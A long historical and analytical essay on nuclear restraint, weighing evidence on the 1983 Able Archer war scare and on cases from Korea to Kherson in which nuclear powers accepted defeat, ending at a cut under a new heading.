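On the evening of 2 November, the Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany went on alert. Leonard Perroots, head of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, learned of the alert three days later and described it in a January 1989 memorandum, reproduced in the State Department's *Editorial Note* (2021). One squadron in each regiment had orders to arm its aircraft and be ready within 30 minutes to attack. If every regiment received the same order, at least 108 aircraft were involved. One squadron asked permission to leave off its radar-jamming pods because of an unexpected weight problem, and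 Perroots's analysts inferred that it was loading weapons it had never carried before.

Perroots told his commander that the activity was probably a reaction to the exercise, and that there wasn't enough evidence to justify raising the readiness of American forces. A second report, which didn't come until December, showed that the Soviet 4th Air Army in Poland had gone on alert too. The head of the Soviet air force had ordered the alert, which "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Perroots wrote that he was not sure what advice he would have given if he had known in November what he learned later.

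His advice mattered because KGB analysts, according to Gordievsky, had predicted that a real Western attack would start from a NATO alert stage called State Orange. American forces were simulating that stage when Perroots spoke to his commander. If those forces had begun arming in earnest, Soviet intelligence would have seen the exercise turn into the attack preparations it had been told to look for.

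The memorandum Perroots sent to several senior officials as he retired led to an investigation by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an independent panel that advises the White House. The board's 94-page report of February 1990 drew on hundreds of documents and more than 75 interviews, and stayed secret until 2015. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) lists the Soviet measures the report describes. Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 missions to gather intelligence on the exercise, helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them, and nearly all other flying stopped from 4 to 10 November.

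The board had "little doubt" that the exercise had genuinely worried the Soviets. It thought that some of their forces appeared to be preparing to pre-empt or answer a NATO strike, and that the United States might have put relations "on a hair trigger". It also criticised two intelligence estimates from 1984 for ruling out any Soviet fear of imminent conflict. But the board interviewed American and British officials, who could only infer what Soviet commanders were thinking, and it admitted that it was hard to tell how worried those commanders were.

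Two CIA officials who replied to Perroots accepted that the alert was abnormal but pointed out that only air units had taken part. A country expecting nuclear war would presumably ready its long-range missiles too. A Soviet missile officer has since said that some missile bases did raise their alert level and practise launches, so American intelligence seems to have missed some of the activity, as Perroots suspected. But the officer said his superiors had attributed the extra vigilance to the national holiday on 7 November, not to Able Archer.

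### The missing pages

The State Department first published Perroots's memorandum in February 2021, in its official history of American foreign relations. It withdrew the volume in 2022 and reissued it in January 2025 without the 15 pages on Able Archer. Jones reports in a *Washington Post* article, *State Department Erases 15 Pages of Nuclear History*, that he noticed the gap while rereading the volume. A computer comparison of the whole series with older copies found no other deletion like it.

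The department told Jones that it had removed the pages because of his lawsuit. He had sued the CIA for the original memorandum, and the courts ruled that the agency could withhold the document because the CIA had not been properly involved in the 2021 publication. The courts did not order the department to delete anything. In April 2025 the Trump administration dismissed all nine members of the outside committee that oversees the series.

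The National Security Archive republished the pages on 14 November 2025, so anyone can still read them. The deletion is no reason to doubt the memorandum, since the department's own historians had transcribed it. But the original is still secret, and the transcription has gaps. Some are in the CIA's reply, and the lines missing there may help show how serious the alert was.

### The view from the Warsaw Pact

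Miles uses East German, Czechoslovak and Soviet records to argue that there was no war scare. He shows that RYaN was not a working alarm system in 1983. The KGB had placed it in a research institute, where scientists were trying to build a computer system to sort through huge amounts of intelligence. A month before Able Archer, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, told the East Germans that "the central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken." The allied services did not settle their list of 292 indicators until 1986. Markus Wolf, East Germany's foreign intelligence chief, considered the project a waste of time.

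Eastern observers were also familiar with the exercise. An East German military overview described the script in advance and noted that the scenario did not reflect NATO's real assessment of the international situation. A Czechoslovak report on the autumn manoeuvres gave Able Archer little more than a page. Rainer Rupp, East Germany's best-placed spy at NATO headquarters, reported no sign of preparations for war. Soviet officers listened to the hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear release network and believed they would recognise a real release order.

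The Soviet leadership seems to have ignored the Able Archer exercise. The Politburo had met in emergency session the day after the attack on the Korean airliner, but its first two meetings after the exercise dealt mainly with domestic business. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, was gravely ill, and according to his security detail no advisers rushed to his bedside. In September, when a satellite wrongly reported incoming American missiles, the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had dismissed the alarm, and the General Staff had immediately accepted his judgement. Miles argues that the General Staff would have questioned that judgement if they had expected an attack.

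In July 1981, when he was still head of the KGB, Andropov told the East German security minister that the United States "is preparing for war, but it is not willing to start ...". He believed the Americans wanted enough military superiority to "declare checkmate" without fighting.

### How far the rebuttal goes

Miles makes it hard to believe that the Politburo came close to ordering a strike. His case is weaker on the Soviet armed forces, partly because he published it the year before Perroots's memorandum came out. He argues that the alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise moved on to nuclear use, when anyone who feared a trick should have been most alarmed. But according to the advisory board's report, most Soviet flying was suspended until 10 November. The signals report on the 4th Air Army gives the dates 2 to 11 November, although these may be the dates of the exercise rather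 than the alert. If the alert did continue past 9 November, Miles loses one of his best arguments.

Some of his other evidence predates the exercise. The East German overview was a forecast, so it can't show how anyone reacted when the new messages began to arrive. Its title also refers to a related exercise, although Miles says its contents cover both. Andropov's remark about American intentions was more than two years old by November 1983. In June 1983, he told Averell Harriman, a former American ambassador, that war might come "through miscalculation".

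A Soviet General Staff analysis from February 1984, quoted by the National Security Archive, also sounds less calm than the East European reports. It found that NATO's 1983 exercises were so realistic that they were hard to tell from preparations for a real attack. This may be partly rhetoric, since the analysis appeared in a military journal whose readers would expect some alarm about NATO. But it shows that Soviet officers were discussing the danger of confusing an exercise with preparations for an attack.

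The calm reports also do not settle what Soviet officials knew or feared, because Moscow did not tell its allies everything and the KGB's archives remain largely closed. Many of the Soviet officials who denied that there had been a scare did so in interviews between 1990 and 2007, and such interviews are no better as a kind of evidence than Gordievsky's recollections. But these officials outnumber him, and nobody has found the telegram on which he based his claim about the exercise.

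The board's evidence has the opposite weakness, because intercepted orders can show that aircraft were armed but not why. Gordievsky never believed that an attack was coming and suspected that RYaN was some kind of internal political ploy. The CIA officials who answered Perroots suggested that Andropov might have played up the threat to win military support for his rise to power. The title of a newer article by Douglas Selvage, recommended in Rocky Mountain Navy's *Book Shelf 24-7* (2024), refers to the "bureaucratic origins" of the war-scare thesis.

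The evidence best fits a limited scare, in which Soviet air commanders took precautions against an attack they thought possible but unlikely, while the political leaders either didn't know or didn't care. Historians have not agreed on this. *The Six Minute War*, Michael Dobbs's new book on 1983, retells the story as a near-disaster. Lewis (2026) suspects in *Unfriendly Exchange*, a review of the book, that there was a scare but that "it happened only on the Soviet side". Americans at the time dismissed Soviet expressions of fear as propaganda and learned of the unusual military activity only slowly.

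Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, largely accepts Miles's account but asks how much it proves about nuclear stability. If Able Archer was a familiar annual event, it was a weak provocation, and we can't infer from its quiet passing how the same leaders would have handled a stronger one. Torigian thinks Petrov's false alarm may be the better test.

### Why fear of attack is not a preference for catastrophe

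Even if the board was right that some Soviet officers were preparing to strike first, that would not mean they considered defeat worse than nuclear war. In Ellsberg's framework, where peace is worth 1 and suffering the first blow 0, even a leader who wants peace above all will strike once an enemy attack seems likely enough. The more a first strike is worth, the less likely that attack has to seem. The leader's enmity, e, doesn't affect this choice because losing peacefully isn't an option. A leader who fears attack assigns a higher value to r, the chance of catastrophe that remains if the leader holds back.

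Soviet military doctrine lowered the threshold for using nuclear weapons. A CIA study based partly on secret Warsaw Pact writings, and published by the National Security Archive in 2025, concluded that Soviet planners thought the first massed nuclear strike could win a war. They therefore had "a strong bias for preemption on a massive scale". The Pershing II missile gave them a further reason to strike first once they judged that NATO was about to use nuclear weapons, because they might lose the chance to respond if they waited. The same study acknowledged uncertainty about how far the war scare reflected real fear.

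Doctrine describes what officers planned for, but a political leader would have had to approve any pre-emptive strike. That leader might well have seen far less value in striking first than the planners did, as Leonid Brezhnev's distress during a 1972 launch exercise suggests. No one knows what Andropov would have done with a credible warning.

We can infer very little about Soviet leaders' preferences from the fact that they didn't strike. On a scale where peace is worth 1 and being attacked first is worth 0, if they thought the chance of an attack was 1%, we can conclude only that they valued striking first at less than 0.99. Even if they thought it was 30%, which is more than any document supports, they could still have valued striking first at almost 0.7. Lewis worries less about a leader who would choose nuclear war than about a panic in which sensible and cautious people stop thinking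 clearly, and nothing that happened in 1983 rules out such a panic.

There is slightly better evidence about defeat in Andropov's fear of "checkmate". He expected the Americans to gain a decisive advantage and use it to get their way without a war. In January 1984 Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on Reagan's National Security Council staff, made a similar judgement. He thought Soviet leaders were not very nervous about an immediate clash but were "very nervous" about how the balance of power would look in five to ten years. According to the advisory board, a Soviet computer model with 40,000 weighted factors had calculated that by 1984 Soviet power was only 45% of American power. (Miles's evidence that RYaN's computer was unfinished need not contradict this, because another summary of the board's findings places the model in the defence ministry.)

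A leader who considered such a decline worse than nuclear war would have had a motive to fight before it went further. None of the records that Miles cites shows anyone proposing this. Andropov asked for talks, and told Vice President Bush in November 1982 that if the two governments did not behave soberly, "the result could only be catastrophe." This suggests that e was below 1 for the gradual loss of a superpower's position. The evidence is weak because the loss was still years away and the Soviets could hope to avoid it by other means.

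### What Reagan concluded

Reagan's view of Soviet fears changed between 1983 and 1984, although probably not because of Able Archer alone. On 10 October 1983 he watched an advance copy of *The Day After*, a television film in which Soviet nuclear weapons destroy Lawrence, Kansas. He wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". That autumn he also attended a briefing on the American plan for nuclear war, which he found sobering. The film and the briefing dealt with what a war would do, not with whether the Soviets expected one.

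On 16 November 1983, Reagan wrote in his diary about setting up a direct channel to the Soviets outside the bureaucracy. Two days later, a week after the Able Archer exercise ended, he described them as "so paranoid about being attacked" that the United States ought to tell them nobody intended to attack. He added, "What the h--l have they got that anyone would want." He didn't mention the exercise in either entry. On 16 January 1984, he gave a televised speech calling for a more constructive relationship with Moscow and stressing that both countries had an interest in avoiding war.

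Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, gave two accounts that are hard to reconcile. In December 1988, according to interview notes that the State Department published with the Perroots memorandum, he said Reagan had thought the Soviets were either strangely paranoid or faking fear to intimidate him, and was prepared to ignore them in either case. He also said the January 1984 speech was part of a long-planned shift from building up American strength to diplomacy. But in 2009 McFarlane recalled that the Soviet reaction to Able Archer had been on Reagan's mind during a trip to Asia from 8 to 14 November 1983, and that the two of them had discussed it several times.

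The later recollection is doubtful because no daily intelligence briefing for the president mentioned Able Archer during the exercise, and the Defense Intelligence Agency took a week to report that Soviet aircraft had stopped flying. The 1988 account conflicts with the diary, which shows that Reagan wanted to reassure the Soviets, not ignore them. McFarlane may still have been right that the speech was not a response to the exercise, since most of the intelligence about the Soviet alert reached senior officials after Reagan gave the speech.

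That intelligence did affect Reagan later. On 14 June 1984 he wrote that the Soviets might be plotting against the United States, but that "maybe they are scared of us & think we are a threat". He wanted to meet their leader and find out. Five days later William Casey, the director of the CIA, sent him a memo describing "a rather stunning array of indicators" of unusual Soviet behaviour. Casey argued that the military measures demanded too much of the Soviets to be bluster. Reagan called the events "really scary". The next day the people who had mainly written the CIA's own estimate urged Casey to make clear that he had not meant to suggest any immediate danger.

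In his memoirs, Reagan admitted that he and his colleagues had taken for granted that the Russians knew the United States would never strike first. The advisory board called that assumption an "especially grave error". He could correct it without giving up anything he cared about, and the Pershing II missiles began arriving in West Germany within two weeks of Able Archer. His new interest in reassuring Moscow therefore isn't evidence that he would have accepted defeat to avoid nuclear war.

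## Have nuclear powers accepted defeat rather than use their weapons?

Nuclear powers have lost wars and territory several times without using nuclear weapons. The United States failed to unify Korea and lost in Vietnam, the Soviet Union left Afghanistan, Pakistan gave up the heights it had seized at Kargil, and Russia abandoned the city of Kherson. In most of these cases, someone at least considered a nuclear option. Leaders rejected it for different reasons, and the reason matters because a leader who thinks the bomb won't work can reject it however much they hate losing.

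### Korea, 1950–51

In November 1950 American-led United Nations forces were close to occupying all of North Korea when a large Chinese army drove them back. President Truman had hoped to unify the country and now risked losing all of it. On 30 November he told reporters that the atomic bomb was under active consideration and that commanders in the field would decide whether to use it. Pauly (2010) notes in *Containing the Atom* that this was untrue, but it alarmed Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, so much that he flew to Washington to plead against using the bomb. A second statement that day, reproduced in The President and the Bomb's *1952 FRUS Staff Study* (1952), explained that considering a weapon was "always implicit in the very possession of that weapon".

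Other allies were worried too. *Korea and the Atomic Bomb* (1950), a Canadian diplomatic memorandum of 3 December, warned that an atomic attack could split the Atlantic alliance and that the war in Korea might turn into a third world war. It added that the attack would waste the "ultimate strategic weapon in an area of secondary importance". That last objection is an argument for saving the bombs for a war with the Soviet Union, not for restraint.

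Some American generals doubted that the bomb would help. Later in the Korean War General Lawton Collins, the army chief of staff, told a meeting recorded in the State Department's *Memorandum of the Substance of Discussion* that he was "very skeptical" about using it on the battlefield. The communists had dug in along a 150-mile front, and tests the week before had shown that well-protected men could survive close to an explosion. In November 1951 a majority of American voters favoured using the bomb in Korea, according to *Nuclear Weapons and the Korean War*, so public opinion was not the obstacle.

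Truman never ruled out using nuclear weapons in Korea. In April 1951 he sent bombers and nine atomic bombs to the Pacific in case China or the Soviet Union widened the war. By then the front had steadied, and the armistice of 1953 left the border close to where it had started. Truman gave up on unification but kept South Korea, so we can infer little from his restraint about what he would have done if the Chinese had been about to drive his army off the peninsula.

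### Dien Bien Phu, 1954

In the spring of 1954 the Viet Minh, the communist-led movement for Vietnamese independence, besieged a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu. France had no nuclear weapons, so an atomic strike depended on President Eisenhower.

American officers disagreed about whether atomic weapons would work. An army study in March concluded that they could relieve the garrison, but other branches attacked the study on military and political grounds and the army chief, Matthew Ridgway, ordered it shelved, according to Vietnam War Commemoration's *Army Planning Division Completes A Study*. A Pentagon study group thought three tactical weapons would be enough to smash the Viet Minh effort, according to an exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books.

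The most useful record is by Robert Cutler, Eisenhower's national security assistant (Cutler, in *Memorandum by the Special Assistant to the President for National Security Affairs*). On 29 April, officials on the National Security Council's planning board discussed dropping one "new weapon" on Viet Minh reserves behind Dien Bien Phu, or lending one to France for the purpose. They wondered whether French airmen could drop it accurately and whether the French government would dare. They also worried that Britain and France might be frightened into closing American air bases on their soil. They expressed little fear of retaliation. One view was that neither Moscow nor Beijing wanted a nuclear war while the United States was so far ahead. Another was that using the bomb would deter China, which might otherwise think the Americans were afraid to use their greatest advantage.

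Cutler took these questions to Eisenhower and Vice President Nixon the next morning. They thought an atomic bomb was very unlikely to be effective in the jungle around Dien Bien Phu, and that ordinary bombs and napalm would work better. But they also thought the United States might tell the French that if they wanted some atomic bombs, "we might give them a few." Someone wrote "question of law" in the margin.

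Later accounts make Eisenhower sound more principled. In Nixon's memoirs, Eisenhower tells Cutler that the United States certainly could not use the bomb unilaterally. In the version historians quote most, from Stephen Ambrose's biography, Eisenhower says the boys must be crazy, and that America could not use "those awful things" against Asians twice in under ten years. Ambrose cited an interview with Eisenhower, but an Eisenhower Library official later found that Ambrose had greatly exaggerated how much time the two men spent together. Eisenhower may well have felt some revulsion, but Cutler's memorandum, written the same day, records a practical objection and an offer to share the weapons.

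It is unclear whether anyone made that offer. Mediapart's *Dien Bien Phu* (2014) repeats a French diplomat's memory of Secretary of State John Foster Dulles asking the French foreign minister, Georges Bidault, "Would you like two atomic bombs?" Bidault reportedly declined because they would endanger the French troops even more. Dulles said he could not have made such an offer because the law forbade it, and the American ambassador blamed a misunderstanding. The garrison surrendered on 7 May. For the United States this was a relatively minor defeat, the loss of an ally's position in a colonial war, yet the president still didn't reject using the bomb outright.

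### Vietnam, 1968–75

In January 1968 North Vietnamese troops surrounded an American base at Khe Sanh, and President Johnson feared a defeat like the French one at Dien Bien Phu. Without telling him, his commanders began planning to use nuclear weapons there. *How Close Did the United States Actually Get to Using Nuclear Weapons* (Milonopoulos, 2018) reconstructs the episode from declassified cables.

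On 1 February Earle Wheeler, now chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked the commanders in the Pacific whether the area had suitable nuclear targets. Admiral Ulysses Sharp replied that a group in Okinawa was already working on a plan codenamed Fracture Jaw, though he thought the chance of using it "very remote". William Westmoreland, who commanded American forces in Vietnam, did not think he needed nuclear weapons yet, but wrote that nuclear or chemical weapons would be "active candidates" if the situation changed dramatically. Johnson objected as soon as he learned of the idea, on 2 or 3 February, but the planning continued for another week. It stopped after a rival for the presidency said on television that he knew of demands for nuclear weapons. An aide remembered Johnson as "extraordinarily upset".

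Johnson's officials already had good reasons to reject the plan. Milonopoulos cites a 1966 CIA memorandum and a 1967 Pentagon-funded study by scientists, which both found that the political harm would far outweigh a small military benefit. The scientists also pointed out that big American bases would make better nuclear targets than scattered guerrillas if Moscow or Beijing ever supplied the other side with such weapons. According to *Fracture Jaw*, an article on the plan, Johnson worried about drawing China into the war. Khe Sanh held, so he never had to choose between using nuclear weapons and losing the base. But he refused a request to prepare for that choice and told his advisers that he didn't want to be asked to make it.

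Nixon, who became president in 1969, was more willing to consider using nuclear weapons. That summer he warned North Vietnam that he would take drastic action unless the peace talks made progress by 1 November. His national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, had a small staff plan a sudden offensive known as Duck Hook. The plan was mainly to bomb the country and mine its ports, but the planners' papers also listed nuclear strikes on mountain passes into Laos and on railways to China. Nixon dropped the offensive in the autumn. His secretaries of state and defence opposed it, large anti-war protests were coming, and he had come to doubt that it would work.

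Instead Nixon secretly raised the alert level of American nuclear forces in October, hoping to frighten Moscow into pressing Hanoi for concessions. *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century* (Perkovich, 2026) reports that neither government seems to have been affected. In his memoirs Nixon wrote that he had considered tactical nuclear weapons as a "knockout blow" but rejected them because the uproar at home and abroad would have given his presidency the worst possible start. That fits the record, though it flatters him, since he abandoned the plan under pressure. On a tape from April 1972 he tells Kissinger that he would "rather use the nuclear bomb" than bomb the dikes. Kissinger says that would be too much, and Nixon urges him to think big. Nixon may have been showing off, but he doesn't sound as if he found the idea unthinkable.

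American troops left in 1973, and South Vietnam fell in April 1975. The United States had lost about 58,000 people in a war that four presidents had called vital. Its territory, government and most of its alliances remained intact.

### Afghanistan, 1979–89

The Soviet Union lost about 15,000 soldiers in Afghanistan, which it had invaded in December 1979 to prop up a communist government. The published Politburo records contain no sign that anyone suggested using nuclear weapons. In November 1986, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev described to the Politburo a problem that more firepower would not have solved. The army held Kabul and the provincial centres but could not establish authority over the land it took, and it had "lost the battle for the Afghan people."

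Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, wanted his troops out of Afghanistan within two years, and the last of them crossed the border in February 1989. The government they left behind survived until 1992, a few months longer than the Soviet Union. The withdrawal is weak evidence about nuclear restraint because Soviet leaders had no useful nuclear option to reject and could still hope that their ally would survive.

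### Moscow and the American alert of October 1973

The remaining cases involve two nuclear powers, so the danger of shared catastrophe was more direct. In October 1973 Egypt and Syria, both armed by Moscow, were losing a war they had started against Israel. Israeli troops had surrounded an Egyptian army despite a ceasefire. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, proposed sending a joint Soviet-American force and warned Nixon that if the Americans refused, he might have to consider acting alone. American officials responded overnight by raising the alert level of their forces worldwide, including nuclear forces.

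Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who sat in on the Politburo's meetings, described its reaction in a 1995 memoir. The members were astonished, and the defence minister wanted to mobilise troops in reply. Alexei Kosygin, the prime minister, said it was not reasonable to go to war with the United States "because of Egypt and Syria", and Yuri Andropov, who ran the KGB, said they would not unleash a third world war. Brezhnev thought Nixon was too nervous and preferred not to respond, and the others went along with him.

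The Politburo may not have been giving anything up when it appeared to strongly prefer an ally's defeat to a world war. Israelyan did not think the leaders had ever meant to send troops. If he was right, Brezhnev abandoned only a bluff. The leaders also may not have believed that war was close. Kissinger said in 1985 that the alert had involved recalling some people from leave and readying some more bombers, and that "We were far from a decision to go to nuclear war." Perkovich calls Kissinger often duplicitous but thinks this version is close to what Moscow perceived at the time. Washington then made Israel let supplies through to the trapped Egyptian army, so Egypt avoided a worse defeat and the Soviet Union lost mainly influence.

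(Israel's reported last-resort nuclear option in the same war belongs with threats to a nation's survival.)

### Kargil, 1999

Early in 1999 Pakistani soldiers secretly occupied mountain posts near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. Both countries had tested nuclear weapons the year before. India fought to retake the posts, and by the start of July Pakistan was losing. Its prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, flew to Washington and met President Clinton at Blair House, the presidential guest house, on 4 July to ask for help.

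Bruce Riedel, the White House official who took the notes, wrote in 2002 that Clinton asked whether Sharif knew his own army was preparing nuclear missiles. Sharif seemed taken aback. He denied ordering this, said he was against it, and said he feared for his life at home. By the end of the day he had agreed to withdraw.

Pervez Musharraf, the army chief who had planned the operation, later denied the story and wrote that Pakistan's nuclear force was not yet operational in 1999. Perkovich finds that the authoritative leaders of India and Pakistan made no credible nuclear threats during the war. That finding is compatible with the story, because an army can prepare missiles without threatening anybody, and Perkovich treats secret preparations as more serious than announced ones. But the claim that Pakistan made such preparations rests on unpublished American intelligence.

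Sharif's decision is better evidence about him than about Pakistan's generals. He gave up ground that Pakistan had held for a few months, knowing that he might lose office for it. Musharraf overthrew him in October. Sharif can't have been certain of that in July, and he was also facing India's advance and American pressure, so his decision is only weak evidence that a leader may accept a threat to his own rule when the alternative is a wider war.

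### Kherson, 2022

Russia's retreat from Kherson is the most recent case and has the most alarming estimates of nuclear risk. In September 2022, seven months after Russia invaded Ukraine, its front in the north-east collapsed. Ukrainian troops were also closing in on Kherson, the only regional capital Russia had captured since the invasion, where about 30,000 Russian soldiers were positioned with the Dnipro river behind them. On 21 September President Putin promised to use "all weapon systems available to us" if anyone threatened Russia's territorial integrity, and added, "This is not a bluff". Nine days later he declared four Ukrainian regions, including Kherson, to be part of Russia.

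American officials took the risk of a Russian nuclear strike in Ukraine very seriously. Your Valley's *US scrambled to urge Putin not to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine* cites a book by the journalist Bob Woodward, which says intelligence put the chance of a tactical nuclear strike at 50% if Ukraine surrounded the Russian troops at Kherson. 112.ua's *Russia prepared to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine in 2022*, relaying a New York Times report, traces the estimate to an intercepted conversation in which the Russian general Sergey Surovikin discussed using such weapons to keep Ukrainian forces from crossing the Dnipro and reaching Crimea. Analysts had previously put the risk at 5 to 10%. Perkovich gives the estimate as up to 50% if Russian lines failed dramatically and Russia's hold on Crimea was in doubt.

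These figures are all conditional, and people often drop the condition. A notice for Kühn (2026), in *What We Know And What We Don’t Know About The Fall Crisis*, gives only a likelihood of "fifty percent or higher". Suppose the analysts saw a one-in-five chance that the front would collapse, a 50% chance of nuclear use if it did and a 5% chance if it didn't. The overall risk would then be 14%, which is still frightening but far below 50%. The estimates were also for Russian use of a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, which might or might not have led to a war with NATO. And they were American guesses about Putin, so they don't show what he thought would happen.

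Washington tried both to warn and to reassure Moscow. ABC News' *US scrambled to urge Putin not to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine* reports that Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, told his Russian counterpart, Sergei Shoigu, "We know you are contemplating the use of tactical nuclear weapons in Ukraine". Arms Control Association's *Russian Officials Talk Nuclear War, U.S. Intelligence Says* lists other contacts, including a meeting in Ankara on 14 November between the heads of the CIA and Russian foreign intelligence. When Shoigu called several Western capitals to claim that Ukraine might set off a radioactive "dirty bomb", American officials feared that he was preparing an excuse for a nuclear attack, according to ABC 17 News' *US prepared ‘rigorously’ for potential Russian nuclear strike in Ukraine*.

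On 27 October 2022 Putin said that a nuclear strike on Ukraine would make no sense, "neither political nor military" (quoted in National Security Desk, *We know you are contemplating the use of tactical nuclear weapons*, 2026). On 9 November Russia announced that it was leaving the city of Kherson, and its soldiers withdrew across the Dnipro over the next few days.

Putin therefore gave up a city that he had declared Russian six weeks earlier and had promised to defend with every weapon he had. He would not have done that if he had thought losing it was worse than nuclear war. But he saved the army, so the disaster that worried the Americans, the destruction of 30,000 troops, never happened. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *USA forces AFU to allow 30,000-strong Russian group to quietly retreat* (2025), Woodward claims that the United States helped prevent this. The Ukrainians, he reports,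 planned to pursue the retreating troops with massive strikes, and Washington made them hold back because of the nuclear risk. If Woodward is right, the American government accepted a smaller victory for its partner to lower the chance of catastrophe, and this made Putin's retreat easier to bear.

### What has come out since

Other officials have also described that autumn as dangerous, but no Russian minutes or orders are public. William Burns, the CIA director at the time, said in 2024 that there had been "a genuine risk of a potential use of tactical nuclear weapons", as quoted by National Security Desk. Rose Gottemoeller, a former deputy head of NATO, told a conference in Dublin in July 2026 that she believed Putin had been prepared to strike and that others talked him out of it, according to The Irish Times' *Putin was talked out of using nuclear weapon against Ukraine* (2026). She had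 left NATO in 2019, so she was presumably relying on what others told her.

Perkovich tries to be more systematic. Voice of America had counted 135 Russian "nuclear threats" between the invasion and December 2024. He asks of each statement whether the leader who controls the weapons made it, whether it came with a clear demand, whether the losses met Russia's own criteria for nuclear use, and whether Russia needed to act at once. He also asks whether any physical moves were secret, rare and better suited to an attack than to protecting the weapons. He finds only one serious threat in the war, in September and October 2022. His evidence on physical moves is thin because the intelligence is still secret, and he has heard only "vague allusions" to activity that may have been preparation.

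A new account of a private channel to the Kremlin appeared in October 2026. Meduza's *An American lawyer helped open a backchannel between Biden’s White House* (2026), which summarizes a Financial Times investigation, describes how Richard Conn, a corporate lawyer with long experience in Russia, worked through intermediaries to get a "conciliatory" message from the Biden administration to Putin in the autumn of 2022. One intermediary was Matthias Warnig, a former East German secret police officer and old friend of Putin's. Meduza's *A lawyer, a banker, and Putin’s ex-Stasi friend* (2026) reports that Conn and a colleague believed they had helped pull the world back from the brink, but that people still dispute whether Putin was serious. People who carry messages in a crisis tend to think their messages mattered, and Putin was also hearing from the Pentagon, China and India at the time.

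In November 2026, Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, wrote that Ukraine and the West had already created situations in which Russian doctrine allowed a nuclear strike, but that Moscow had seen no "direct necessity" for one. His remark fits the view that the stated conditions for nuclear use don't bind Russia's leaders. *Кремль використовує ядерну риторику, щоб змусити Захід зупинити українські удари* (2026), a Ukrainian account of an assessment by the Institute for the Study of War, reports the remark. The institute's analysts think the Kremlin regularly uses Medvedev to frighten the West, so he was probably trying to make the next threat sound credible, but he still had to admit that Russia hadn't carried out the earlier ones.

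### Why did they hold back?

*The Fall Crisis of 2022* (Kühn, 2025) reviews the main theories of why states don't use nuclear weapons and concludes that, without verifiable evidence, all of them can explain Russia's behaviour to some degree. The older cases are better documented, but more than one theory fits them too.

Fear of retaliation was strongest where the opponent or its backers could hit back, as at Kherson. In Korea and Vietnam, leaders worried that China or the Soviet Union would join in or widen the war, though Cutler's notes on Dien Bien Phu barely mention this fear. Nearly every case involved doubts about the weapons' military value, whether because troops were well protected, as Collins noted, or because of the jungle around the French garrison. Allied opinion also mattered in practice because the United States needed its allies' air bases.

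The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that these reasons are not enough. In her view, a moral prohibition on first use developed after 1945, and by the time of Vietnam it had made American leaders unwilling even to treat nuclear weapons as an ordinary option. There is good evidence that something like this existed early on. The minutes of a National Security Council meeting in March 1953 record Eisenhower and Dulles agreeing that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would somehow have to be destroyed, which strongly suggests that they felt constrained by it. Milonopoulos regards Johnson's anger over Fracture Jaw as something of a success for the taboo.

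Critics think "taboo" is too strong a word. T. V. Paul instead describes a tradition of non-use, which leaders keep up largely because breaking it would damage their reputation and set a precedent, and which they could abandon if the stakes were high enough. Others point to surveys in which many Americans approve of nuclear strikes. The hardest objection to answer is that leaders almost always had practical reasons to refuse as well, so we don't know what they would have done with a nuclear option that looked both safe and effective.

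A leader can also obey a taboo without believing in it. In 1969 Nixon apparently had few moral objections to using nuclear weapons, but he expected an uproar from people who did object. Perkovich describes how the Biden administration deliberately used this kind of pressure in 2022. It avoided nuclear hints and helped to get the G20 leaders to declare that "the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons is inadmissible". Putin has several times mentioned international condemnation when denying that he was making nuclear threats. That may be an excuse, but it suggests he thought condemnation could harm him.

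These explanations affect what we can infer about e, the leader's enmity. Suppose conceding is safe and using the bomb carries a 10% chance of general nuclear war. The table shows how low e must be for a leader to prefer defeat. In the last column, the leader also thinks a victory won with nuclear weapons is worth only 0.7, because of the shame or the damage to alliances. All the numbers are invented, and we assume that losing after using the bomb is no worse than losing without it.

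| Chance of losing even after using the bomb | e must be below, if any victory is worth 1 | e must be below, if a nuclear victory is worth 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

A leader who thinks the bomb would probably win the war but still refuses to use it must consider defeat far less bad than catastrophe, which means a low e. A leader who thinks the bomb almost useless could make the same decision with an e of nearly 1. Afghanistan is close to the bottom row, so we can learn almost nothing about e from it. Korea and Vietnam are probably somewhere in the middle, because some officers thought the weapons would help and others did not. Even there, the upper limits on e are well below 1, which is consistent with the leaders then accepting the loss and carrying on governing.

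### Losing a war is not losing the country

None of these leaders faced conquest. Truman, Johnson and Nixon were fighting thousands of miles from home, and Gorbachev could bring his army back across the border. Sharif and Putin gave up land that their own troops had recently seized. An e well below 1 for such losses is weak evidence about e for the fall of a regime or the end of national independence. Israel's nuclear option in 1973 and Putin's remark in 2018 about a world without Russia concerned these greater losses.

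Perkovich makes a similar exception in his summary of the record, where he concludes that it is too dangerous for leaders to act as if they will start a nuclear war unless they seem to have no other way to save their nation from massive destruction. American estimates of the nuclear risk in 2022 also rose with the size of the potential loss. Analysts worried more about Russia having an army trapped than about it losing the city of Kherson. They also worried about Crimea, which Russia had held since 2014 and was in no immediate danger of losing that autumn.

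## Did leaders who promised nuclear war rather than defeat mean it?

For most of the Cold War, NATO's declared policy was to use nuclear weapons first if it could not otherwise stop the Soviet army from taking Western Europe. President Eisenhower probably meant to carry it out, at least in his early years in office. Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, later said he had advised both of them never to use nuclear weapons first and believed they had agreed. The promise is poor evidence of what a leader intended, because a leader who did not intend to keep it had just as much reason to make it.

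### What the promise implied

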